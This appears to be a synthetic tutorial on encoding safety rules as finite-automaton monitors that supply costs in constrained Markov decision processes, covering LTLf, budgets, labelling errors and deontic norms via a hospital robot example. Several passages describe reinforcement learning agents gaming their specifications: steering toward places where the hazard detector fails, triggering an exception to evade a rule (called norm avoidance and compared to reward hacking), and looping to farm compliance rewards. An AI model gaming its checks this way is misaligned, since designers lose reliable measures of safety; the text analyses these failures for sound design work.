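# Automaton-defined costs in constrained Markov decision processes

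## Rules, monitors and constrained decision problems

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) models an agent that makes a series of decisions under uncertainty. The agent earns reward, and a second quantity, its cost, has to stay within a budget on average. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, use the model to train agents to do a task well while rarely causing some kind of harm. One way to specify the harm is to write a safety rule in a formal language and turn it into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton processes the agent's behaviour step by step and emits a cost when the agent breaks the rule.

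The method takes its languages for rules about behaviour over time from formal verification, the part of computer science that deals with proving programs correct, and its budget from optimisation theory. The rules and the budget do not obviously fit together, because a rule such as "never enter the ward with wet wheels" applies on every occasion, while a budget limits an average. The main question about the method is how far a limit on the average can substitute for the rule.

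### States, labels and traces

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a Markov decision process (MDP) as a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. For a delivery robot in a hospital, the state might be its position on the floor plan and its current load, and the actions might be moves in each direction. At each step, the robot takes an action a in its current state s, moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and receives the reward r(s, a, s′). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the robot takes each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode.

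The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps:

J_r(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E_π means the average over episodes in which the agent follows π. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, so later rewards count less unless γ = 1.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this assumption because it means an agent can maximise reward without remembering how it reached its current state.

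Rules rarely mention raw states. A hospital robot's state consists of its coordinates and load, while the hospital's rules are about spills and wards. Labels connect the two. A label is a statement about the current step that is either true or false, such as "on the mat", and a labelling function L lists the true ones. The labelled MDP in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) attaches labels to states. Toro Icarte and colleagues attach them to transitions (s, a, s′), so a label can also describe the agent's action. In their running example, a robot fetches coffee and mail in an office and breaks any decoration it steps on. The description uses labels such as "coffee", "mail" and "decoration" and omits the rest of the floor plan.

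An episode's trace is its sequence of label sets, and a prefix is the part of a trace up to some step. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives the standard definitions of both. A rule is a condition that each trace either satisfies or violates, so wrong labels can lead to a wrong verdict. If the robot's floor sensor misses a puddle, the trace contains no spill, and the episode satisfies the rule whatever the robot does next.

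### Rules about order

Under one rule, the robot may not enter the ward after stepping in a spill until it has used the mat. It obeys this rule if it meets a spill, then the mat, then the ward, but breaks it if it meets the mat, then a spill, then the ward. Both episodes contain the same three labels and end at the same spot in the ward, so no cost function of the current state and action can give the right answer in both cases.

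The difficulty is general because temporal rules refer to entire trajectories, whereas the Markov assumption ties rewards to the present state and action, as Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) point out in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*. The mismatch affects the agent's choices as well as the scoring. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that has two safe paths through a hazardous region, where every moment inside adds to the cost. The paths cross, and a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing exceeds its cost limit, so at that point it has to know which path it came by. In an experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), a policy given only the current state could not fully comply with a constraint that depended on history.

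The repair is to put the missing memory into the state. For the ward rule, the robot's past matters only through one question: has it stepped in a spill since it last used the mat? A finite automaton can hold the answer in its internal state. An automaton that processes the trace and detects violations in this way is a monitor, and the pair (s, u) of environment state s and monitor state u is a product state. When the agent moves from s to s′ by action a, the monitor moves from u to

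u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′))

where δ is the monitor's transition function. The probability of reaching (s′, u′) is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the monitor state that δ gives, and zero otherwise. The monitor adds no randomness of its own, and the combined system is again an ordinary MDP. At the ward door, "dry wheels" and "wet wheels" are now different states. Entering from the first costs nothing and entering from the second costs 1.

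A reward machine is an automaton like a monitor, except that it outputs rewards instead of costs. Toro Icarte and colleagues showed that a policy over product states earns the same expected return in the combined MDP as in the original problem with the machine running alongside, so standard algorithms apply without modification. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) takes the same approach to costs and gives the agent the monitor's state along with its usual observations.

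One drawback is that the state space grows, since every environment state may now occur with every monitor state. Another is that a finite automaton has finite memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine cannot, for example, count the visits to a state. For the same reason, a finite automaton cannot track a rule such as "never enter the ward more often than you have used the mat" if episodes can be arbitrarily long.

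### Four temporal operators

Rules in English are ambiguous about time, so most of the literature writes them in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas combine labels with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and add temporal operators, which refer to later steps. LTL began as a language for concurrent programs that may run forever, and its traces are infinite, but episodes usually end. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies the variant for finite traces, LTLf, in which the four temporal operators have the following meanings.

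| Operator | True at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next φ (○φ) | step i + 1 exists and φ is true there | spill implies next mat |
| always φ (□φ) | φ is true at step i and at every later step | always not ward |
| eventually φ (◇φ) | φ is true at step i or at some later step | eventually mat |
| φ until ψ (φ U ψ) | ψ is true at some step j, with j at or after i, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1 | not ward until mat |

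Only "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

It is tempting to write the ward rule as "always (spill implies (not ward until mat))". This asks too much. "Until" requires the mat to turn up at some point, so a robot that steps in a spill and goes straight back to its charger, without going near the ward, would break the rule. The hospital only wants to keep wet wheels out of the ward. The right operator is "weak until", written W, which *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) defines by making φ W ψ true if either φ U ψ is true or φ stays true to the end. So the rule is

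□(spill → (¬ward W mat))

where ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "implies". The spill, the mat and the ward are separate places, so no two of the labels are ever true at the same step.

The choice between finite and infinite traces can change what a formula means. On an infinite trace, "always eventually charger" means that the robot keeps returning to its charger forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace the same formula means only that the robot is at its charger at the last step. A designer who copies a formula from the infinite setting into an episodic one may therefore get a rule they did not intend.

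Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true. A designer can therefore write the formula and have software build the monitor from it.

### Safety rules and liveness rules

Monitors suit some rules much better than others. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave this distinction its standard form, for infinite traces. A safety rule prohibits something bad that cannot be undone once it happens. In the notation of *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019), a set L of traces is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside L, there is some k such that no continuation of the first k steps of σ belongs to L. Those first k steps form a bad prefix. The ward rule is a safety rule because nothing the robot does after entering the ward with wet wheels can undo the violation. Its bad prefixes are the finite traces in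 which the robot has already done so.

A liveness rule requires something good to happen, and this remains possible after any finite stretch of behaviour. "Keep returning to the charger" is a liveness rule, so a robot that has stayed away for a million steps has not yet broken it.

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One of their examples is "until". "Not ward until mat" requires that the robot not enter the ward before using the mat, which is a safety property, and that it eventually use the mat, which is a liveness property. Weak until keeps only the safety part, which is why it suits the hospital.

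The distinction between safety and liveness matters because a cost must be assigned to a particular step. For a safety rule, the monitor can emit the cost at the step that completes the bad prefix. On an infinite trace, no step establishes that a liveness rule has been violated. If episodes end, the last step settles whether the robot ever used the mat, but by then the robot can no longer correct a failure to do so. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that the word "liveness" is not fully appropriate for "eventually" on finite traces.

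### The budget

With a monitor in place, each step produces a reward r and a cost c, usually 1 on a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost J_c(π) has the same form as J_r(π), with costs in place of rewards. A constrained MDP is then the problem

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. Quint and colleagues allow several costs, each with its own limit. The standard reference is a 1999 book by Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as the study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, so the theory did not start out as a theory of safety.

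Much of the literature discounts costs as it discounts rewards, so a late violation counts for less than an early one. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that is easier to interpret, in which episodes have a fixed maximum length H and the average undiscounted total cost per episode must not exceed the threshold.

Either way, the constraint applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process whose temperature should stay out of a danger zone. The constraint keeps the expected cost below a certain value over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations. If d = 0.1, a policy that breaks the rule once in every tenth episode meets the budget, and so does one that breaks it ten times in every hundredth episode, though the hospital might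 see a large difference between them.

When a designer subtracts a fixed penalty λc from the reward, the frequency of violations depends on which policy turns out to be optimal. In a constrained MDP, the designer instead sets the acceptable frequency, and training adjusts the multiplier λ until the agent meets that limit.

The right penalty coefficient is hard to guess in advance. In Ant-Circle, a simulated task from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a coefficient of 1 produced agents that ran up massive costs, and a coefficient of 5 produced agents that never learned to earn any reward. Sometimes no coefficient works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. A simple policy does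 this, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards makes an agent learn it.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) raise a different objection to fixed penalties, that they weaken accountability. Anyone can check a trained model against a stated limit, and raising the limit visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez et al. apply this argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may be better for soft preferences. The argument seems right as far as it goes, though a budget above zero also relaxes a rule that contains the word "never", even if it does so openly.

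### The delivery robot

This example is small enough to work through by hand. The robot has to make a delivery to the ward under the ward rule. Its only decision is which of two routes to take at the start of each episode. The short route earns a reward of 10, but with probability 0.2 the robot steps in a spill on the way and enters the ward without using the mat. The long route is slower and earns 6, but the robot never breaks the rule on it.

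There is no discounting. The monitor emits a cost of 1 if the robot breaks the rule, which can happen at most once per episode, so a policy's expected cost is its probability of a violation. Always taking the short route gives J_r = 10 and J_c = 0.2. Always taking the long route gives J_r = 6 and J_c = 0. The robot may also pick its route at random. The route is its only decision, so it cannot turn back to the mat after a spill, and training cannot reduce the short route's 0.2 probability of a violation. The hospital still has to choose d.

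## Writing a safety rule as an automaton that reports violations

Before the hospital can choose a budget, it needs a monitor that turns the ward rule into costs. The construction comes from Quint and colleagues, who start from a set C of prohibited trajectories, each a finite sequence of transitions (s, a, s′). Three functions lead from a transition to a cost. A translation function T : S × A × S → Σ maps the transition to a symbol from a small alphabet Σ. A recognizer D moves a finite automaton one step on that symbol and returns the automaton's new state. A cost assignment G : Q → ℝ gives each automaton state a number. The cost function is the composition

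c = G ∘ D ∘ T

The automaton is deterministic, with a finite set Q of states, a transition function δ : Q × Σ → Q, a start state q₀ and a set F of accepting states. Despite the name, reaching an accepting state means that the agent has broken the rule. The automaton resets to q₀ at the start of each episode. The cost G is usually 1 on F and 0 elsewhere, though Quint and colleagues also learn a cost that rises as the agent gets closer to a violation.

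The short formula leaves out the monitor state u, on which the output of D also depends. Written in full, the cost is

c(s, u, a, s′) = G(δ(u, T(s, a, s′)))

which is an ordinary cost function on product states.

The labelling function L is a translation function whose symbols are sets of labels. Some translation functions do much more. For the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball, Quint and colleagues wrote one that locates the ball and the paddle in the latest frame. It outputs the symbol L if the paddle was too far to the left and the agent did not move right, and R if the paddle was too far to the right and the agent did not move left. The automaton then only has to detect three identical symbols in a row. Most of the judgement about what counts as unsafe is in the image-processing code, where a mistake is harder to spot than in the automaton.

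Their no-dithering rule is simpler. It prohibits the moves left, right, left, right in succession, and the mirror image. As a regular expression, a formula for patterns in strings, the prohibited sequences are

.\*((ℓr)²|(rℓ)²)

where the dot matches any symbol, the star allows any number of repetitions, the square repeats a pattern twice and the bar means "or". The expression matches any sequence that ends in four alternating moves. The outer brackets matter. Quint and colleagues print the rule without them, and under the usual conventions the right-first pattern would then count only if it made up the whole episode so far.

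The automaton needs eight states: a start state, three for progress through left-right-left-right, three for progress through right-left-right-left, and a violation state. Every transition not shown in the diagram leads back to the start state.

### The ward rule as a table

At most one of the labels "spill", "mat" and "ward" is true at each step, so the monitor for the ward rule has four possible inputs. The monitor starts in the state "dry".

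| Monitor state | spill | mat | ward | none | Cost on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | wet | dry | dry | dry | 0 |
| wet | wet | dry | violated | wet | 0 |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | 1 |

On the trace spill, mat, ward, the monitor moves to wet, returns to dry and stays there, with costs 0, 0, 0. On the trace mat, spill, ward, it stays in dry, moves to wet and then moves to violated, with costs 0, 0, 1.

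### After the first violation

The violated state in this table is absorbing, meaning that no label leads out of it. This follows from the definition of a safety rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) defines a regular safety property as one whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise, and uses an automaton that accepts exactly those prefixes. Any continuation of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so the automaton can never leave its accepting states.

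A monitor can instead reset and count further violations. To build one for the ward rule, the designer replaces the last row of the table with a copy of the "wet" row. Suppose the robot breaks the rule, wipes its wheels, and breaks the rule again. There are three possible totals, depending on whether the monitor resets, is absorbing and emits its cost at every step in the violated state, or is absorbing and emits its cost only on entry.

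| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | mat | spill | ward | none | mat | spill | ward | |
| Absorbing, cost at every step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Absorbing, cost on entry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resetting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The total of 5 depends mostly on how early the violation came. In a 100-step episode, a violation at step 3 would give a total cost of 98, and a violation at the last step would give 1. A designer can end up with this version by accident. MASA, the software library Goodall and Belardinelli used in their experiments, emits a cost of 1 whenever the automaton's next state is accepting, and the automaton stays in its current state when no transition matches. A violation state without outgoing transitions therefore keeps adding a cost of 1 at every step until the episode ends.

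Emitting the cost once, on entry, most closely matches a rule that says "never", because the total is 1 if the robot ever broke the rule and 0 otherwise. Manganaris and colleagues argue that for hard safety, whether the rule is ever broken is the right thing to learn, and that it is easier to learn than a sum of future costs. The drawback is that further violations in the same episode add nothing to the total, so once the robot has entered the ward with wet wheels, the cost gives it no reason to use the mat. Ending the episode at the first violation hides this problem in a simulator, but in a real hospital the robot is still there with wet wheels.

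A resetting monitor still deters violations after the first, but it no longer tracks whether the formula is true of the whole episode. The designer also has to choose which state it resets to, and the right choice depends on the kind of duty. If it returns to "dry" after a violation, the robot can leave the ward and come back in with wet wheels at no cost. If the designer copies the "wet" row instead, re-entry costs 1 again, but so does every step the robot spends inside, unless "ward" is true only at the moment of entry.

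The no-dithering expression already works as a counter, because it matches sequences that end in a violation. With .\* added at the end, it would match sequences that contain one, and the automaton would stay in its accepting state after the first violation. If an agent alternates left and right for 20 steps, the expression as it stands matches at every step from the fourth on, 17 times in all. An automaton that returns to its start state on the move after each violation reports only four, at steps 4, 9, 14 and 19.

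### Regular expressions or temporal logic

The ward rule also has a short regular expression:

.\* spill (not mat)\* ward

This describes the violations, whereas the LTLf formula □(spill → (¬ward W mat)) describes the traces that comply, so translating between the two requires a negation.

Regular expressions suit short patterns of consecutive moves but quickly become unreadable for longer ones. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine in two dimensions, Quint and colleagues prohibit sequences of up to four moves that return it to where it started. They used a script to generate the expression, which is thousands of characters long. It can't be checked by reading it, so the script needs to be checked instead.

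The two languages also differ in what they can express. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (2020), note that LTLf has the same expressive power as star-free regular expressions, which cannot describe every regular language. An extension called LDLf can. Suppose a button locks the ward door on one press and unlocks it on the next. Whether the door is locked depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even. An automaton can track this with two states, but no LTLf formula over the label "button" can express it. The simplest remedy is often to add a label, "door locked".

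A short temporal logic formula can require an enormous automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues give a family of LTLf formulas whose length grows roughly as n², while the smallest equivalent automaton grows as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. In these formulas, the agent performs sequences of n actions and must later repeat one of them on command, so the automaton has to track which sequences have occurred. With two actions and n = 5, there are 32 possible sequences, so the automaton must distinguish 2³² sets of them, or about 4.3 billion.

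Rules that people write for robots rarely need automata this large. Goodall and Belardinelli needed five states for a Seaquest rule that required the submarine to surface only with a rescued diver aboard, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. Deadlines are the usual reason an automaton grows, because it has to count steps. The rule "surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver" took 31 states.

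### One automaton or several

A hospital will have more than one rule. If each rule has its own automaton, the product state must record the state of every automaton, so ten rules with three monitor states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for every environment state. Attaching the cost to transitions reduces a resetting monitor to two states, "dry" and "wet", with a cost of 1 for entering the ward from "wet". Ten such monitors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

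Merging automata helps most when the rules require remembering the same thing. "No wet wheels in the ward" and "no wet wheels in the kitchen" both depend on whether the wheels are wet, so one two-state automaton can handle both. De Giacomo and colleagues prove how large the saving can be, using an example with n rewards in which the i-th reward is given if, at step i, the i-th fact is true and all the others are false. The i-th automaton needs about i states, so the full product has on the order of n! states. A merged automaton only has to count steps. For n = 10, the full product has about 3.6 million states and the merged automaton has 11.

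The merged machine is smaller only because it does not record which formula produced each cost. A machine that outputs only the total cannot support a separate budget for each rule, but one that outputs a number per rule can. The growth in product states also matters less for neural networks than for learners that keep a table with an entry for every product state. A network can take the states of ten three-state monitors as ten short vectors, 30 numbers in all, without listing the 59,049 combinations.

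### Four verdicts

A formula that is false at one point in an episode may still come true later. De Giacomo and colleagues borrow four verdicts from runtime monitoring, which checks programs while they run.

| Verdict | The trace so far | Possible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| temporarily true | satisfies the formula | at least one violates it |
| temporarily false | violates the formula | at least one satisfies it |
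| permanently true | satisfies the formula | all satisfy it |
| permanently false | violates the formula | all violate it |

Exactly one verdict applies at each step, and a permanent verdict never changes. For the ward rule, "dry" and "wet" are both temporarily true, and "violated" is permanently false. Only "violated" should produce a cost.

A designer can easily make the mistake of assigning a cost when the formula is temporarily false, as well as when it is violated. Suppose the designer wrote the ward rule with the ordinary "until", which requires the robot to reach the mat. The formula is then temporarily false from the spill until the robot reaches the mat, and each step in that period adds a cost of 1. A robot that drives through a spill and reaches the mat 12 steps later accumulates a cost of 12, although it did nothing wrong. A robot that drives into the ward three steps after the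 spill accumulates a cost of 3, plus 1 for the violation itself, so breaking the rule has a lower cost than following it.

The mistake has two likely sources. Software that compiles an LTLf formula produces an automaton whose accepting states mean that the formula is *true*, the reverse of the convention in Quint and colleagues. If the designer treats every other state as a violation, the temporarily false states are counted along with the permanently false ones. The correct procedure is to work backwards along the transitions from the accepting states and mark every state that can still reach one. The unmarked states are the violations.

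The name "cost" can also mislead. De Giacomo and colleagues define a monitoring reward as a formula with four numbers (r, c, s, f), one for each verdict, and c, for "cost", applies while the formula is temporarily false. In Mountain Car, for example, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, a c of −1 at every step before the goal encourages the agent to hurry. A safety cost belongs in f, which applies when the formula is permanently false. Since that verdict persists, their machine outputs f again at every later step.

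The verdicts also help check the formula. If the compiled automaton has any temporarily false states after the first step, the rule requires something to happen and is not a pure safety rule. The ward rule, written with weak until, has no such states.

### Checks before training

A designer can find most mistakes in a monitor by running a few hand-written traces through it. It is good to start with traces that reach transitions missing from the diagram. For these, Quint and colleagues return the automaton to the start state, while MASA leaves it in its current state. If a designer draws the no-dithering automaton with only the eight arrows that advance the two patterns, each convention gives the wrong result on a different trace.

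| Moves | Correct verdict | Missing arrows return to start | Missing arrows stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right, right, left, right | no violation | no violation | violation |
| left, left, right, left, right | violation | no violation | violation |

Pairs of traces that differ in one step are the most informative. MASA's *LTL Safety Colour Bomb*, a grid-world tutorial, includes a rule that an agent entering a bomb cell must stay there for one extra step. The tutorial runs one trace in which the agent leaves at once and another in which it waits, and only the first should fail. For the ward rule, the useful pair is a spill followed by a visit to the ward and a spill followed by the end of the episode. The second should pass, but it fails if the rule uses "until" instead of "weak until".

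Other tests depend on the software. MASA's function for checking a trace checks only the final state, so with a resetting monitor it can miss a violation in the middle. Comparing the costs step by step avoids this. If two transitions match the same labels, MASA uses the one the designer added first. If the hospital moved the mat onto the ward's threshold, "mat" and "ward" would be true together, and the verdict would depend on the order in which the transitions were added. Running a failing trace and then a passing one tests whether the monitor resets between episodes.

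All of these tests assume the labels are correct. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) notes that the vast majority of work on such task specifications in deep reinforcement learning ignores labelling errors.

A detector's sensitivity is the probability that it fires when its target is present, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when its target is absent. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.99, the detector is right only 65% of the time when it fires, because the other 106 cells can all produce false alarms. Spills are rarer. If one step in a thousand has a spill, then by Bayes' rule a spill detector with the same sensitivity and specificity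 is right only 9% of the time when it fires.

False alarms can make a safe policy look unsafe. Suppose the robot takes 50 floor readings on the long route, which has no mat, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39, and any false alarm makes the monitor report a violation at the ward door. The long route's true cost is 0, but its measured cost is about 0.39, nearly twice the short route's true cost of 0.2.

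Missed spills are worse, because training steers the agent toward them. The agent maximises reward within a budget on *measured* cost, so it does best where the detector fails. If glare hides the spills in one fast corridor, that corridor has a high reward and no measured cost.

Parac and colleagues handle uncertain labels by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. After one coffee alarm, their machine assigns 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee yet". A monitor can do the same and emit, at each step, the increase in the probability of "violated". A robot that enters the ward after one doubtful spill alarm would then incur a cost of about 0.09 instead of 1. The method needs accurate error rates, and it treats each reading as separate evidence, though a camera that misses a puddle in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The error rates can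 also change during training as the policy takes the agent to new places, so the designer should measure them again on the routes the trained robot uses.

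## Writing norms with exceptions, permissions and duties that follow a violation

The ward rule has a single condition, which a trace either satisfies or violates, but many hospital rules have more structure. A robot might be allowed to enter the ward with wet wheels during a fire alarm, but have to call the cleaner if it does so at any other time. Researchers call such rules norms and take their vocabulary from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

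An obligation O(p | q) requires p whenever q is true. The norm is conditional unless q is always true. A prohibition F(p | q) means the same as O(¬p | q). A permission P(p | q) is an exception that lifts a prohibition on p when q is true. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. The example also needs a definition under which turning right counts as proceeding. In a monitor, the labelling function has to supply such definitions.

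### What a formula leaves out

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) proved that no LTL formula can express an obligation, as Governatori had conjectured in 2015. Suppose a formula did express "p is obligatory when q", so that a trace satisfies the formula exactly when it complies with the norm. The negation of the formula would then express that p is not obligatory when q. This is a permission, which no trace can violate, so every trace would satisfy the negation. A trace that complies with the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

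The proof requires the same formula to state the norm and to test for compliance. Testing alone is easy, because □(q → p) is true of exactly the traces that comply with O(p | q), and this is enough to monitor a single safety rule. Problems arise with a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only once another duty has been violated. The standard example in deontic logic is "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently".

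The norms "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently" can be combined into one formula in two ways, but each leaves one norm without effect. If the formula requires compliance with both, the second adds nothing, because a trace without a killing satisfies it automatically and a trace with a killing already violates the first. If the formula accepts any trace in which the agent makes up for each violation, it no longer enforces the first norm, and gentle killing counts as compliance.

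Neufeld and colleagues showed both effects in a grid game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. A "pacifist" merchant must avoid dangerous areas and must hand over its goods if bandits attack it in one. Every route to the market crosses at least one dangerous area. Under the full-compliance formula, the merchant could not leave home. Under the weaker formula, its best route crossed two dangerous areas, although it could have avoided the second. The researchers picked these routes by hand from those that satisfied each formula, so the failures come from the formulas, not from poor training.

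### Formulas for violations

In 1958, Anderson proposed defining "X is obligatory" as "not doing X necessarily brings a sanction". Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning with what they call normative restraining bolts. They write a formula for the violation of each norm, compile it into an automaton, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state.

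In the table, q is the condition that triggers the norm, p is what it requires, e is a deadline and x is the condition for an exception.

| Norm | Meaning | Formula for the violation | Monitor state after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | p at every step where q is true | ◇(q ∧ ¬p) | start state |
| Maintenance obligation | after q, p at every step until e | ◇(q ∧ (¬e U ¬p)) | state before the violation |
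| Achievement obligation | after q, p at least once before e | ◇(q ∧ (¬p U e)) | start state |
| Permission (exception to a punctual obligation) | p may fail where q and x are both true | ◇(q ∧ x ∧ ¬p), with a credit that cancels the penalty | start state |

The formulas specify some details that the English leaves open. A maintenance obligation still applies at the deadline step, but doing p at that step is too late to meet an achievement obligation. If the deadline never arrives, the agent cannot violate an achievement obligation.

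The ward rule is a maintenance obligation. The trigger is a spill, the requirement is to stay out of the ward, and the deadline is reaching the mat, so the violation formula is ◇(spill ∧ (¬mat U ward)). Its monitor is the two-state resetting monitor from the previous section, which returns to "wet" after a violation.

Neufeld and colleagues note that their pacifist merchant would have walked into the second dangerous area if the automaton had not reset, because the penalty would have been the same either way. But resetting also ends an achievement obligation once its deadline is missed, so a robot that is late in reporting a fault has no further reason to report it. If the hospital still wants the report, it needs a second norm that the missed deadline triggers.

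The credit for a permission works if it always coincides with the penalty it should cancel. Suppose a rule prohibits eating any ghost in Pac-Man and a permission allows eating the blue one. If the agent eats a blue ghost and an orange ghost at the same step, the formula for the prohibition is true only once, so the credit cancels the single penalty and the agent incurs none for eating the orange ghost. Putting the exception into the condition of the norm itself is safer. In the fire alarm example, the designer can make the ward monitor emit no cost when "alarm" is true.

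Either way, the agent may gain by bringing about the exception. A robot that can set off the alarm by bumping into a call point can get around the ward rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this behaviour norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. The simplest protection is to define the exception by events the agent cannot cause.

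### Calling the cleaner

The delivery robot can now have two norms. It must not enter the ward with wet wheels, and if it does, it must call the cleaner at the next step. The label "ward" is true only at the moment of entry. The first monitor, the two-state one, emits a cost c₁ of 1 at each wet entry. The second monitor has the states "idle" and "due" and takes c₁ as its input. A wet entry moves it from "idle" to "due". At the next step it returns to "idle" and emits a cost c₂ of 0 if the robot calls the cleaner and 1 if it does not. The episode must continue for at least one step after the robot enters the ward, or c₂ would always be 0.

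Because c₁ is the trigger, the second monitor does not have to track wet wheels itself. If it tracked them and returned to its start state after each missed call, a second wet entry would not create a duty to call.

Suppose calling the cleaner delays the robot and reduces its reward for the episode by 5. On the short route this happens with probability 0.2, so the expected loss is 1.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected wet entries | Expected missed calls |
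|---|---|---|---|
| long route | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| short route, call after a wet entry | 9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| short route, never call | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With a formula that requires full compliance, the short route has a cost of 0.2 whether or not the robot calls, so the robot never calls. With a formula that also accepts a repaired violation, the short route with a call has a cost of 0. The robot then takes the short route every time, even with a budget of zero, and enters the ward with wet wheels in one episode out of five, although the measured cost is zero.

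With two costs, calling the cleaner avoids the second cost but does not remove the first. If the budget is 0.1 for wet entries and 0 for missed calls, the best policy takes the short route half the time, always calls after a wet entry, and earns 7.5.

Fixed penalties can still leave the first violation worthwhile for the robot, because it weighs them against its reward. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) notes that violating both norms always incurs a higher cost than violating only the first, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. But the robot calls the cleaner only if the penalty for a missed call is above 5, and it prefers the long route to the short route with a call only if the penalty for a wet entry is above 15. With penalties of 10 for each, it would drive into the ward with wet wheels and then call the cleaner.

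### Rewarding compliance or charging for violations

The original restraining bolt, from 2019, gave the agent a reward when its behaviour satisfied a formula. This works badly for conditional norms. A robot that never meets a spill complies with the ward rule at every step, so it would collect the reward each time and earn more by prolonging the episode. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles for this reason.

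They work through a small example with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The merchant earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells, and a norm prohibits cutting wood. At each step without a violation, it receives a reward of r for compliance. It has three plausible policies:

- It takes only ore to the market, which takes 10 steps and earns 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ plus the compliance reward.
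- It also cuts and sells wood, which earns another 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰ but loses rγ⁴ for the violation.
- It stays in a dangerous area for 15 steps and collects compliance rewards until its injuries end the episode, with a penalty of 50.

The first policy beats the second only if r > 50 + 100γ⁶, or about 103.1, and beats the third only if r is below about 60.0, so no value of r makes it better than both.

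If the merchant instead pays r for each violation, the first condition is unchanged but r no longer has an upper limit, because staying in the dangerous area now earns nothing and ends in a penalty, while selling the ore is worth about 75. Any r above 103.1 therefore produces the intended behaviour.

Penalizing violations can still lead an agent to do nothing useful. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), a merchant whose only norm was to avoid dangerous areas circled near its home until the episode timed out. It earned no extra reward for longer episodes, but every route to the market involved a violation.

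### The merchant and Pac-Man

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues tested normative restraining bolts in three versions of the merchant game, training for 5,000 episodes in each. The pacifist merchant was penalized 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. It went through the first dangerous area, gave up its goods and avoided the second area. The second merchant was allowed to cut wood only if it was carrying none, and it cut wood once. The third had to reach the market before sunset and took a shorter, less profitable route.

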